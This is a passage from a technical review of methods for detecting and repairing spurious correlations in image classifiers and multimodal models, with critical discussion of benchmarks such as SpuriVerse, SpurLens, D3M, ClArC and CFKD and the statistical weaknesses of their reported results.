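or 6 percentage points, and the largest of the 16 gaps will be about 11 points on average. If she tests each cue at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is $1 - 0.95^{16}$, or 56%. One remedy is to divide the 5% by 16, which raises the gap she must see from about 12 points to about 18. Another is to choose the cue on half of the images and measure its effect on the other half, which also ensures that the test images are new.

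### From one error to a set of images

A multimodal language model answers questions about images in words, without a fixed list of classes, and its training data are usually too large to search for cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from single errors. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong. It then examined these errors and suggested features that might have misled it, which left 1,717 candidates. Two team members reviewed the candidates and kept 194.

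To test each suspected cue, GPT-4o wrote two short scene descriptions with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without. For example, if an umbrella seemed to have made a model answer "rainy" for a sunny scene, both descriptions would be of sunny scenes, but only one would include an umbrella. An image generator made ten pictures from each description. The team kept a cue if at least one of three models was at least 30 points more accurate without it, and 124 passed. The resulting benchmark, SpuriVerse, has 1,364 questions, covering the 124 original images and the ten generated pictures with each cue.

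The generated pictures are new, and the correct answer is the same in both sets. But the generator draws each picture from scratch, so the sets may differ in more than the umbrella. Ten pictures per set is also very few. If a cue had no effect and a model had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, with or without it, chance would produce a gap of at least 30 points 13% of the time. If three models erred independently, at least one would show such a gap for 35% of useless cues. On these assumptions, up to 37 of the 124 cues could be false. The true number is probably lower, because chance gaps are smaller when accuracy is far from 50% and the three models are likely to make similar mistakes. Testing each cue that passed on a second batch of pictures would have removed much of the doubt.

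Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The accuracies for five of them were:

| Model | Original images | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

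None of the 15 models did better than guessing on the original images. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team chose those images from GPT-4o's errors. GPT-4o tied for the lowest score on them but had the third-highest score on the generated pictures. The other models probably share many of GPT-4o's errors, whatever causes them.

The paper attributes the difficulty to the cues because all the models did far better on ordinary questions. But those questions have different answers, so the comparison does not hold the class fixed. The generated pictures without the cue would be a better baseline. The team used them to select the cues but left them out of this comparison.

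Some of the 124 cues may not be spurious correlations. About a third involve objects that often occur together, as when a model labels someone walking with ski poles as skiing. A slightly larger group involves a conspicuous object elsewhere in the picture, such as a person jumping in the centre when the question is about someone sitting in the corner. A model could answer incorrectly by focusing on the wrong person, without learning any link between a cue and an answer.

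### Altering an image until the answer changes

Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, don't need to name a cue in advance. They use an autoencoder, a network with two parts. The encoder compresses an image into a list of numbers $z$, and the decoder $D$ turns such a list back into an image. They change $z$ in the direction that lowers the output of a classifier $f_b$ fastest:

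$$z_\lambda = z - \lambda\, \frac{\partial f_b(D(z))}{\partial z}$$

They increase $\lambda$ until the output has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise again. The decoded image $D(z_\lambda)$ is a counterfactual, a similar picture that the classifier no longer assigns to the class, or assigns with much less confidence. They then give both pictures to a second classifier $f_1$, trained to recognise something else, and calculate the relative change:

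$$R = \frac{f_1(D(z_\lambda)) - f_1(D(z))}{f_b(D(z_\lambda)) - f_b(D(z))}$$

Suppose an alteration lowers a waterbird classifier's output from 0.90 to 0.30 and a water-background classifier's output from 0.80 to 0.59. Then $R$ is 0.21/0.60, or 0.35. A value near zero means the alteration barely changed the second classifier's output, and a negative value means the two outputs moved in opposite directions.

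Each image gives one value of $R$, and the average over many images describes the classifier. Cohen and colleagues averaged over 400 images per class for classifiers of facial attributes. "Male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated in the training labels, but their relative change was low. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" were only weakly correlated in the labels, and their relative change was high. Counting labels would have been misleading in both cases. The average can also hide differences between images. The team examined two images closely and found that the "pointy nose" and "rosy cheeks" outputs fell together in both, but the "smiling" output fell in only one.

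To check the method, they built a biased classifier by adding 0.3 times the output of an "arched eyebrows" classifier to that of a "smiling" classifier. On an example image, the relative change $R$ for arched eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97. This was an easy test, because the classifier that measured the cue was also part of the biased one. The eyebrows accounted for only about 29% of the fall in the biased classifier's output (0.3 × 0.97), so $R$ is not the share of the prediction that depends on the cue.

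On Waterbirds, the team compared a standard classifier with two trained to rely less on the cue, using other researchers' methods. One of these methods, Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO, minimises the loss on the worst group. The AUROCs are for images whose background doesn't match the bird.

| Training method | Relative change, water classifier | Relative change, land classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
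| Standard | 0.35 | −0.36 | 0.69 |
| Group DRO | 0.25 | −0.22 | 0.92 |
| *Just Train Twice* | 0.42 | −0.43 | 0.65 |

The classifier with the lowest relative change did best and the one with the highest did worst, which supports the measure, though there were only three classifiers. The values are hard to interpret because the team trained the water and land classifiers on Waterbirds images too. If they used the training set, where birds and backgrounds are correlated, the water classifier may have learned to recognise waterbirds, and its output would then fall even when the alteration changed only the bird.

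Counterfactual alignment is therefore better at suggesting cues than at testing them. It compares two versions of one image, but the alteration changes whatever the first classifier uses, including core features. Forty facial attributes give 1,560 ordered pairs, and the paper does not correct for the number of comparisons. The method also cannot find a cue that the autoencoder cannot alter, and the Waterbirds autoencoder had trouble altering the birds. A more direct test would reverse the classifiers' roles by altering the image until the water classifier's prediction changes, then checking whether the waterbird classifier's output changes too.

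### Scoring images for a known cue

Once an engineer has a few examples of a cue, she can use a concept direction to find more. Let $a(x)$ be the list of activations in one layer of the network for image $x$, and $h$ the direction that represents the cue. The score is the projection of one onto the other:

$$s(x) = h \cdot a(x)$$

For example, suppose a layer has two features and the ruler direction is (0.6, 0.8). An image with activations (5, 4) scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2, and one with activations (1, 1) scores 1.4, so the first is more likely to contain a ruler.

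Pahde and colleagues fit the direction to the examples from a suspicious cluster, use the score to rank all the images not yet labelled as having the cue, and have a person inspect the highest-scoring ones. They then refit the direction to the corrected labels, which improves it, and repeat the process until the labels stop changing.

They measured how well this ranking separates images with and without a cue, using test images that they had not used to fit the direction. For comparison, they ranked the images by whichever single feature had worked best on a validation set. The results for one layer of a ResNet50 network were:

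| Cue | AUROC, direction | AUROC, best feature | Average precision, direction | Average precision, best feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaster | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Ruler | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Black circle (planted) | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Timestamp (planted) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Pacemaker | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Extra brightness (planted) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

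Average precision matters more than AUROC here because the person inspects only the top of the list. The best single feature for pacemakers had an AUROC of 0.94, but so many X-rays without a pacemaker ranked highly that its average precision was only 0.20.

The direction usually did better than the single feature, but not always. In the next block of the same network, one feature found pacemakers with an average precision of 0.95, against 0.77 for the direction. The choice of layer also matters. In another network, VGG16, the direction for pacemakers had an average precision of 0.16 in an early layer and 0.87 in a later one.

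The ranking also found cues that the existing labels had missed. Among the images without a ruler label, an example from the top 1% of scores contained a ruler. The same method found an unlabelled pacemaker and faint traces of a dermatologist's ink in a skin photograph. The paper shows examples rather than a count, so the number of missing labels is unknown. Each missing label makes the ranking look less accurate than it is, because a correctly found cue is counted as an error.

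A high score is evidence that the ruler is in the image, but not that it changed the prediction. As a step toward testing that, the team traced the score back to the pixels to find the cue's outline. For the timestamp, the overlap between the traced area and the real stamp was 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match. For the black circle, the overlap was never above 0.16, because the networks responded only to its edge. With a good outline, an engineer can cut the cue out, paste it onto other images and repeat the kind of test described at the start of this section.

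### Ranking the images of a class

Scores like these can also divide a class into images that show its cues strongly and images that hardly show them. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, did this for ImageNet. They took the five internal features that contributed most to each of the 1,000 classes, in a robust network like the one Neuhaus and colleagues used. People looked at the images that activated each feature most and judged whether it responded to the class object or to something else. Of the 5,000 pairs of class and feature, 630 were spurious, spread over 357 classes. The spuriosity of image $x$ for class $c$ is

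$$\frac{1}{|S(c)|} \sum_{i \in S(c)} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

where $S(c)$ is the set of spurious features for the class, $r_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are its mean and standard deviation over the class. Otters in water rank high and otters on land rank low. The sets differ by class because the same feature can be core for one class and spurious for another. One that responds to flowers, for instance, is core for daisies and spurious for monarch butterflies.

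The *spurious gap* is the accuracy on a class's ten highest-ranked validation images minus the accuracy on its ten lowest-ranked. Averaged over the 357 classes, it was positive for all 89 models that Moayeri and colleagues tested, mostly between 10 and 30 points. They chose the features by looking at training images before measuring any gap, and they averaged over every class with a spurious feature, so the result isn't inflated by selecting the largest gaps. Each gap also compares images of the same class. But these are natural photographs, so the two groups may differ in other ways. An otter on land, for example, may also be further away or partly hidden by grass.

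The gap for a single class is much less certain. With ten images at each end and an accuracy of about 75%, its standard error is 19 points. This affects the paper's broader conclusion that bias depends more on the training data than on the model, which rests partly on the gaps of different models being correlated across classes, with an average coefficient of 0.69. But all the models were tested on the same 20 images per class. If the ten low-ranked otter images happened to be blurred, every model would do badly on them, and the gaps would be correlated even if no model used the water.

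In 15.7% of the classes, the average gap was negative. For car wheels, the models were 54 percentage points less accurate on the highest-ranked images than on the lowest-ranked ones. The cue was the body of the car, which often led the models to predict one of ImageNet's several car classes instead. Testing only for cues that raise accuracy would miss this kind of reliance.

### Choosing the strongest of many cues

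*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to multimodal models and automates the choice of cues. For an object such as a fire hydrant, GPT-4 proposes 32 things that often appear with it, and the team uses further questions to remove any that are part of the object or hard to detect. An object detector then scores photographs, all of which contain a fire hydrant, for each remaining cue. The team asks the model, in three wordings, whether each photograph contains a fire hydrant, using the 50 or 100 highest-scoring photographs and as many of the lowest-scoring ones. SpurLens reports the cue with the largest gap in the model's answers between the two groups.

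Choosing the largest gap inflates the result, as in the example with 16 useless cues. Hosseini and colleagues measured this effect by putting the photographs in 16 random orders and taking the largest gap. They repeated this 16 times and averaged the 16 largest gaps. COCO in the table is a collection of everyday photographs.

| Dataset and model | Recognised, cue strong | Recognised, cue weak | SpurLens gap | Largest of 16 random gaps |
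|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 20.4 | 10.6 |
| COCO, LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 16.0 | 8.4 |
| COCO, Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 15.2 | 8.7 |
| Hard ImageNet, GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 82.4% | 12.6 | 9.1 |
| Hard ImageNet, Qwen2-VL | 99.3% | 93.4% | 5.9 | 5.3 |

On COCO, random orders produced gaps about half as large as those SpurLens reported. For Qwen2-VL on Hard ImageNet, the random gap was almost as large as the reported one. The random gaps may be slightly too low, because if all 32 proposed cues had survived the filters, the fair comparison would be with 32 random orders, whose largest gap would be about 17% higher. The paper treats the comparison as evidence that its cues are real, which seems right for COCO as a whole. But the comparison gives little support to the size of the gaps or to the cue named for any one object. Measuring each chosen cue's gap on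 photographs not used to choose it would give a fairer figure.

The team also had people label the cues for 20 pairs of object and cue, and the gaps based on these labels had a correlation of 0.988 with the original gaps. This is good evidence that the detector's mistakes have little effect on the measured gaps. The result does not show that the cue caused the gap, because a fire hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller or more dimly lit than one on a street.

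SpurLens can also test whether a model reports objects that are absent. On photographs from ImageNet classes other than the object's own, LLaVA-v1.6 reported the object in 18.4% of those where the cue was strong and 1.0% of those where it was weak. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. However, some of these apparent errors may be correct answers, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, and a picture of a bird feeder is more likely than most to contain an unlabelled bird.

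Hosseini and colleagues also tried Waterbirds, explaining in the prompt which species count as waterbirds. A Qwen model recognised 94.6% of the waterbirds on water and 81.4% of those on land. It misclassified 36.0% of the landbirds on water as waterbirds, compared with 4.0% of those on land. In the notation used earlier, $D_y$ is 13 points for waterbirds and 32 for landbirds. The team gives this experiment little weight because models may make mistakes on such artificial pictures for other reasons. But the pictures are equally artificial on both backgrounds, so this cannot easily explain the gaps. The experiment is also a sounder test than the search through 32 candidates, because it tested only the background, which the makers of the dataset had assigned independently of the bird.

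## Repairs that follow from each kind of finding

The repairs an engineer can make after confirming a cue depend on what she has found. If she has a list of suspect images, she can correct their labels, delete them or give some of them more weight in training. With group labels, she can change the training loss or refit part of the network on balanced groups. With a concept direction, she can alter the network's internal representation. If she can produce images that pair the cue with a class it doesn't usually appear with, she can add them to the training set as counterexamples.

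Correcting labels is the safest repair, provided a person has checked the images. Deleting images is much riskier because it can strengthen the spurious correlation. Giving more weight to the 462 Waterbirds images that Kumar's blur test flagged raised worst-group accuracy. Deleting them would have left a training set of 4,333 images, with only 71 of the original 240 that show a bird on the non-matching background. The share of birds on the matching background would have risen from 95% to 98.4%.

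### Deleting the images that teach the cue

Engineers often prune training data to save computing time. *DROP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) found that existing pruning algorithms can produce highly biased classifiers. But pruning can also weaken a spurious correlation if it removes the images that produce it.

Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, looked for the images from which a network learns a cue. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used its errors early in training to measure how hard each image was. Then they drew a vertical line through 100 images of one class, 2% of that class, trained a new network, and drew the same line through test images of another class. The network misclassified nearly all the test images with the line when the 100 training images were the hardest of their class, but hardly ever confused the two classes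 when they were the easiest.

This is probably because a network that already recognises an easy image by its core feature gains little from the line, whereas on a hard image the line may be the only feature that lowers the loss. In one training set of celebrity faces, half of the men wore glasses and none of the women did. Removing the hardest 10% of the images of men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses. Removing up to 97% of the images of men with glasses, starting with the easiest, did not help.

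If the engineer doesn't know who wears glasses, she can still delete the hardest images of each class. This worked on the faces because glasses had little effect on difficulty, so the hardest images included many with glasses. It would fail on Waterbirds, where water makes waterbirds easy to classify, so the hardest ones are mostly on land. Mulchandani and Kim therefore used group labels there. They deleted the hardest images only from the groups that carry the cue and evened out the class sizes, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.9%, compared with 74.8% for standard training.

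The claim that pruning needs no knowledge of the cue holds only for fairly weak cues. An engineer who suspects a particular cue can label a small sample of images for it and check whether those without the cue are harder than those with it. If they are, she shouldn't delete the hardest images.

### Selecting images by their effect on the worst group

Difficulty is an indirect sign of harm. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, estimate how each training image affects the groups on which the classifier does badly. They approximate the classifier's margin on a validation image $z$ (a measure of its confidence in the correct class) as a sum over the training images in the set $D$:

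$$\text{margin}(z) \approx \sum_{i \in D} \tau(z)_i$$

The number $\tau(z)_i$ is the estimated contribution of training image $i$. It comes from the gradients of many networks, typically 100, each trained on half of the data. Averaging over the validation images in group $g$ gives $\tau(g)_i$, and the score of a training image is

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\, \tau(g)_i}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}$$

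where $\ell_g$ is the classifier's loss on group $g$. Groups with a high loss count for more. Suppose there are only two groups, with losses of 1.5 and 0.1, and a training image lowers the margin on the worse group by 0.01 and raises it on the better one by 0.02. The weights are 4.48 and 1.11, so $A_i$ is about −0.004. D3M removes every image with a negative score, including this one, although it helps one group more than it hurts the other.

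On Waterbirds, D3M raised worst-group accuracy from 57.9% to 87.2%, using group labels for the validation images but not for the training images. Deleting images until all the groups were the same size, which requires group labels for the training set, gave 85.5%. On a task of judging age from faces, D3M reached 75.6%, compared with 68.5% for equalizing group sizes, and removed fewer images.

Small differences between methods mean little here, because scores for the same method can differ between papers by more than most of the gains reported for new methods. Just Train Twice scored 63.6% on Waterbirds in Jain and colleagues' comparison, while its inventors reported 86.7%. Group DRO scored 72.5% in the same comparison and 86.0% in Mulchandani and Kim's table.

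AUTO-D3M, a version that uses no group labels, finds the direction along which the $\tau$ values of a class's validation images vary most. It treats the 35% of images at one end as the weak group, and reached 81.0% on Waterbirds. In the standard Waterbirds validation set, half of each class is on the unusual background. If only 5% were, as in the training set, at least six out of seven images in the supposed weak group would have the usual background.

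The later *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* uses its separate difficulty scores for the cue and the core feature to choose informative images with and without the spurious correlation, which avoids estimating each image's effect. Standard training on a 10% subset of Waterbirds chosen this way improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33%.

### Training for the worst group

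With a group label for every training image, the engineer can keep all the images and change the objective. Sagawa and colleagues' Group DRO replaces the average loss with the loss on the worst group. As Delzer and Bender describe it, the method also adds a term that favours small groups:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \left( L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, $L_g$ is the mean loss in group $g$, $n_g$ is the number of images in that group, and $C$ is a setting. With $C = 1$, the extra term on Waterbirds is 0.134 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.017 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training on one group at a time is unstable, so in practice the algorithm updates the network on all groups at every step and gradually gives more weight to groups with a high loss.

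A large network can minimise the group DRO loss by memorising the minority images. Its training loss is then close to zero in every group, but it can still rely on the background. Group DRO therefore also needs strong weight decay or early stopping.

### Refitting the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) assumes that the network has learned to recognise the bird but gives the background too much weight in its final decision. It freezes everything except the last layer and refits that layer on a set $B$ with equally many images from each group:

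$$\min_{w,\,b} \; \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{(x,y) \in B} \ell\bigl(w \cdot h(x) + b,\; y\bigr)$$

where $h(x)$ is the frozen network's list of features, $w$ and $b$ are the weights and constant of the last layer, and $\ell$ is the loss. This is fast, and the balanced set can be small. But the smallest group limits its size: the Waterbirds training set would supply 56 images per group, or 224 in all. DFR works better with images that the network has not trained on, because it may have memorised the others. It also can't help if the frozen layers never learned the core feature.

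### Removing a concept direction

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) is a family of repairs that need examples with and without the cue, preferably from one class, to find its direction. The projective version, P-ClArC, sets the amount of the cue to the same value in every image. If $a$ is the list of activations in one layer, $v$ the cue's direction with length 1, and $z$ the average activations of images without the cue, then P-ClArC replaces $a$ with

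$$a' = a - \bigl(v \cdot a - v \cdot z\bigr)\, v$$

The ruler direction from the previous section is (0.6, 0.8). If $z$ is (1, 1), it has a score of 1.4. An image with activations (5, 4) scores 6.2. P-ClArC subtracts 4.8 times the direction, leaving (2.12, 0.16), which scores 1.4. That direction then gives later layers no information about whether the image contained a ruler.

P-ClArC applies its projection to every image. Suppose a photograph without a ruler has activations (3, 2) because of the lesion itself. Its score is 3.4, so P-ClArC changes the activations to (1.8, 0.4), which removes part of the evidence about the lesion. A single projection also applies to all classes, so removing information about flowers to correct predictions for monarch butterflies would harm predictions for daisies.

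Pahde and colleagues call this collateral damage, and their results show how large it can be. They compared P-ClArC with a reactive version that changes only the images meeting a condition, such as appearing to contain the cue. The accuracies on test images without the cue were:

| Images | Planted cue | P-ClArC | Reactive P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | black circle | 82% | 87% |
| Endoscopy | timestamp | 83% | 97% |
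| Chest X-rays | extra brightness | 72% | 81% |

The paper concludes that all the repairs kept accuracy on clean images high. That seems too generous to one method, which scored 14 points lower on endoscopy images than its reactive version. The reactive version requires a decision about each image, so it combines a group-level repair with instance-level detection, and the detector's mistakes will affect the repair.

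Another version, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), leaves the activations alone and retrains the network to ignore the direction. In simplified notation, it minimises

$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \bigl(\nabla_a f(a) \cdot v\bigr)^2$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual loss, $\nabla_a f(a)$ is the rate at which the output changes with the activations, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. RR-ClArC can apply the penalty to some classes and not others. It still depends on an accurate direction, and if $v$ also captures part of the lesion, the network learns to ignore that too.

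### Adding counterexamples

None of these repairs supplies new images, which is a serious limitation when a minority group has only a handful. The engineer can collect or generate more. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) presents counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which generates images from the classifier's mistakes.

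CFKD alters each image until the classifier changes its prediction, using an image generator to keep the result realistic. A teacher, who may be a human expert, then judges whether the true class has changed. Suppose the classifier labels a gull over the sea "waterbird" but labels the altered picture, which shows the same gull in a forest, "landbird". The teacher says that it is still a waterbird, so CFKD adds the picture to the training set with that label. If the alteration had turned the gull into a sparrow, "landbird" would have been correct, and CFKD would discard the picture.

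The added images tend to fall in the minority groups, and the method can create such images even if the original data contain none. The teacher needs to know birds but doesn't have to name the cue or supply group labels. To decide when to stop, CFKD uses *feedback accuracy*, the share of altered validation images for which the teacher agrees that the class changed.

### A comparison with eight minority images

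Delzer and Bender compared five repairs under conditions much harsher than those in Waterbirds. They built two versions of each of four datasets, with 800 training images and 200 validation images per version. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the class in 98% of the images of both classes, so there were two minority groups. In the asymmetric version, the cue occurred in half the images of one class and 2% of the other, so there was one minority group. Every minority group had 8 training images and 2 validation images.

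The four datasets were:

- Squares, where the brightness of a small square determines the class and the background brightness is the cue
- Smiling, with faces where the cue is how bold a watermark is
- Blond, with faces where the cue is gender
- Camelyon17, with tissue images where the class is the presence of cancer and the cue is a hospital's colour cast

A ninth dataset, Follicles, contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles and an uncontrolled correlation between a follicle's size and its stage of growth. For each of the nine variants, Delzer and Bender trained one biased classifier and applied all the repairs to it. They report average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the four groups. With the true group labels the results were:

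| Dataset | No repair | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
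| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean of the nine | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD did best on six of the nine variants and had the highest mean. Group DRO and P-ClArC gained less but improved all nine. A method can have a good average and still do poorly on one group. On symmetric Camelyon17, CFKD beat P-ClArC by 6.6 points on average, but its worst-group accuracy was 45.9%, compared with 62.6% for P-ClArC.

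DFR scored low partly because of the experiment's design. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender refitted the last layer on 32 of the original training images, 8 from each group. The biased classifier usually classified all of these correctly already, so there was almost no error left to learn from. On Follicles, with 93 images per group and an initial accuracy of 81.6% on them, DFR gained 10.2 points. Delzer and Bender also applied Group DRO to the finished classifier instead of training with it from the start. The comparison is therefore a fair test of repairing a given classifier with no additional data, but it does not show how well DFR works with new balanced images.

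### Repairs with automatic group labels

True group labels are rarely available, so Delzer and Bender repeated the experiment with labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps. They could not get usable labels for four of the nine variants: both versions of Blond, symmetric Camelyon17 and one version of Smiling. In the text they identify the Smiling version as the symmetric one, but their tables include results for that version and none for the asymmetric one, so the text is probably wrong.

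On Blond, the heatmaps often clustered by background colour instead of gender. On Camelyon17, a black bar across a few images stood out more than the colour cast. Even the successful cases needed much adjustment and usually required someone who already knew the cue to draw the clusters by hand. For symmetric Smiling, only 6 of the 30 non-smiling faces that SpRAy put in the bold-watermark group belonged there.

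CFKD uses no group labels, so its results stay the same. For the other repairs, average group accuracy with true labels and with SpRAy labels was:

| Dataset | DFR, true / SpRAy | Group DRO, true / SpRAy | P-ClArC, true / SpRAy | RR-ClArC, true / SpRAy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 |
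| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 |

True labels did better in 14 of the 20 comparisons, so label quality probably matters. The individual differences are much less informative, because chance alone can apparently produce gaps of 7 to 9 points. On symmetric Squares, SpRAy mislabelled only about 3 of the 1,000 images, yet RR-ClArC scored 7.2 points higher with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones. On asymmetric Squares, SpRAy's labels were also almost perfect, yet P-ClArC scored 9 points lower with them.

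### Why two validation images are too few

The noise probably comes from how the settings were chosen. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC have many settings, such as which layer to change, and Delzer and Bender chose the combination with the highest average group accuracy on the validation set. In a symmetric dataset, each minority group has only two validation images, so its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. One of these images changes the average over the four groups by 12.5 points, while an image from a majority group, which has 98, changes it by about a quarter of a point, so the four minority-group images largely determine which combination is chosen.

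Suppose a poor repair classifies half of all minority images correctly. It has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. If the engineer tries 20 such settings and their errors are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one gets a perfect minority score. A good repair that is right on 90% of minority images will miss at least one of the four 34% of the time, and could then score lower than a poor repair that got all four right by chance.

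The experiments show signs of this. For RR-ClArC on symmetric Squares with true labels, three settings tied for best on the validation set, and the 79.6 in the table is the average of their test results. On symmetric Smiling, the result dropped from 68.7 to 57.0 because mislabelled validation images led to the wrong choice of setting. Another of the top 20 settings, trained with the same SpRAy labels, did about as well on the test set as the best model with true labels, so bad training labels were not the main cause of the drop.

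Collecting a few dozen more minority-group images for validation would therefore be an easy improvement, even if the engineer adds none of them to the training set. It would also let her check whether a repair had worked.

### How far to trust the result for CFKD

CFKD avoided this problem because it used feedback accuracy to choose its stopping point, and that measure uses four altered versions of each of the 200 validation images. But the teacher in these experiments was another network, trained on a version of the data without the spurious correlation. The other repairs were not given that data, and an engineer who had it could train her classifier on it directly.

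The network stood in for a human expert, who could do the same job without unbiased data. The expert would have to judge four altered versions of each training and validation image, or 4,000 pictures for each constructed dataset, and would make some mistakes. The comparison also isn't independent, since Bender helped to develop CFKD and both authors co-wrote Bender and colleagues' paper on it. The gains on Squares and Smiling are large enough that CFKD probably helps under these conditions, but other researchers should test it with human teachers.

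On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left average group accuracy at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause. The altered tissue images looked plausible to them, but they lacked the expertise to tell whether an alteration had changed the signs of cancer or only the colour. A pathologist might have been able to tell, which is a reason to involve one before using CFKD on medical images.
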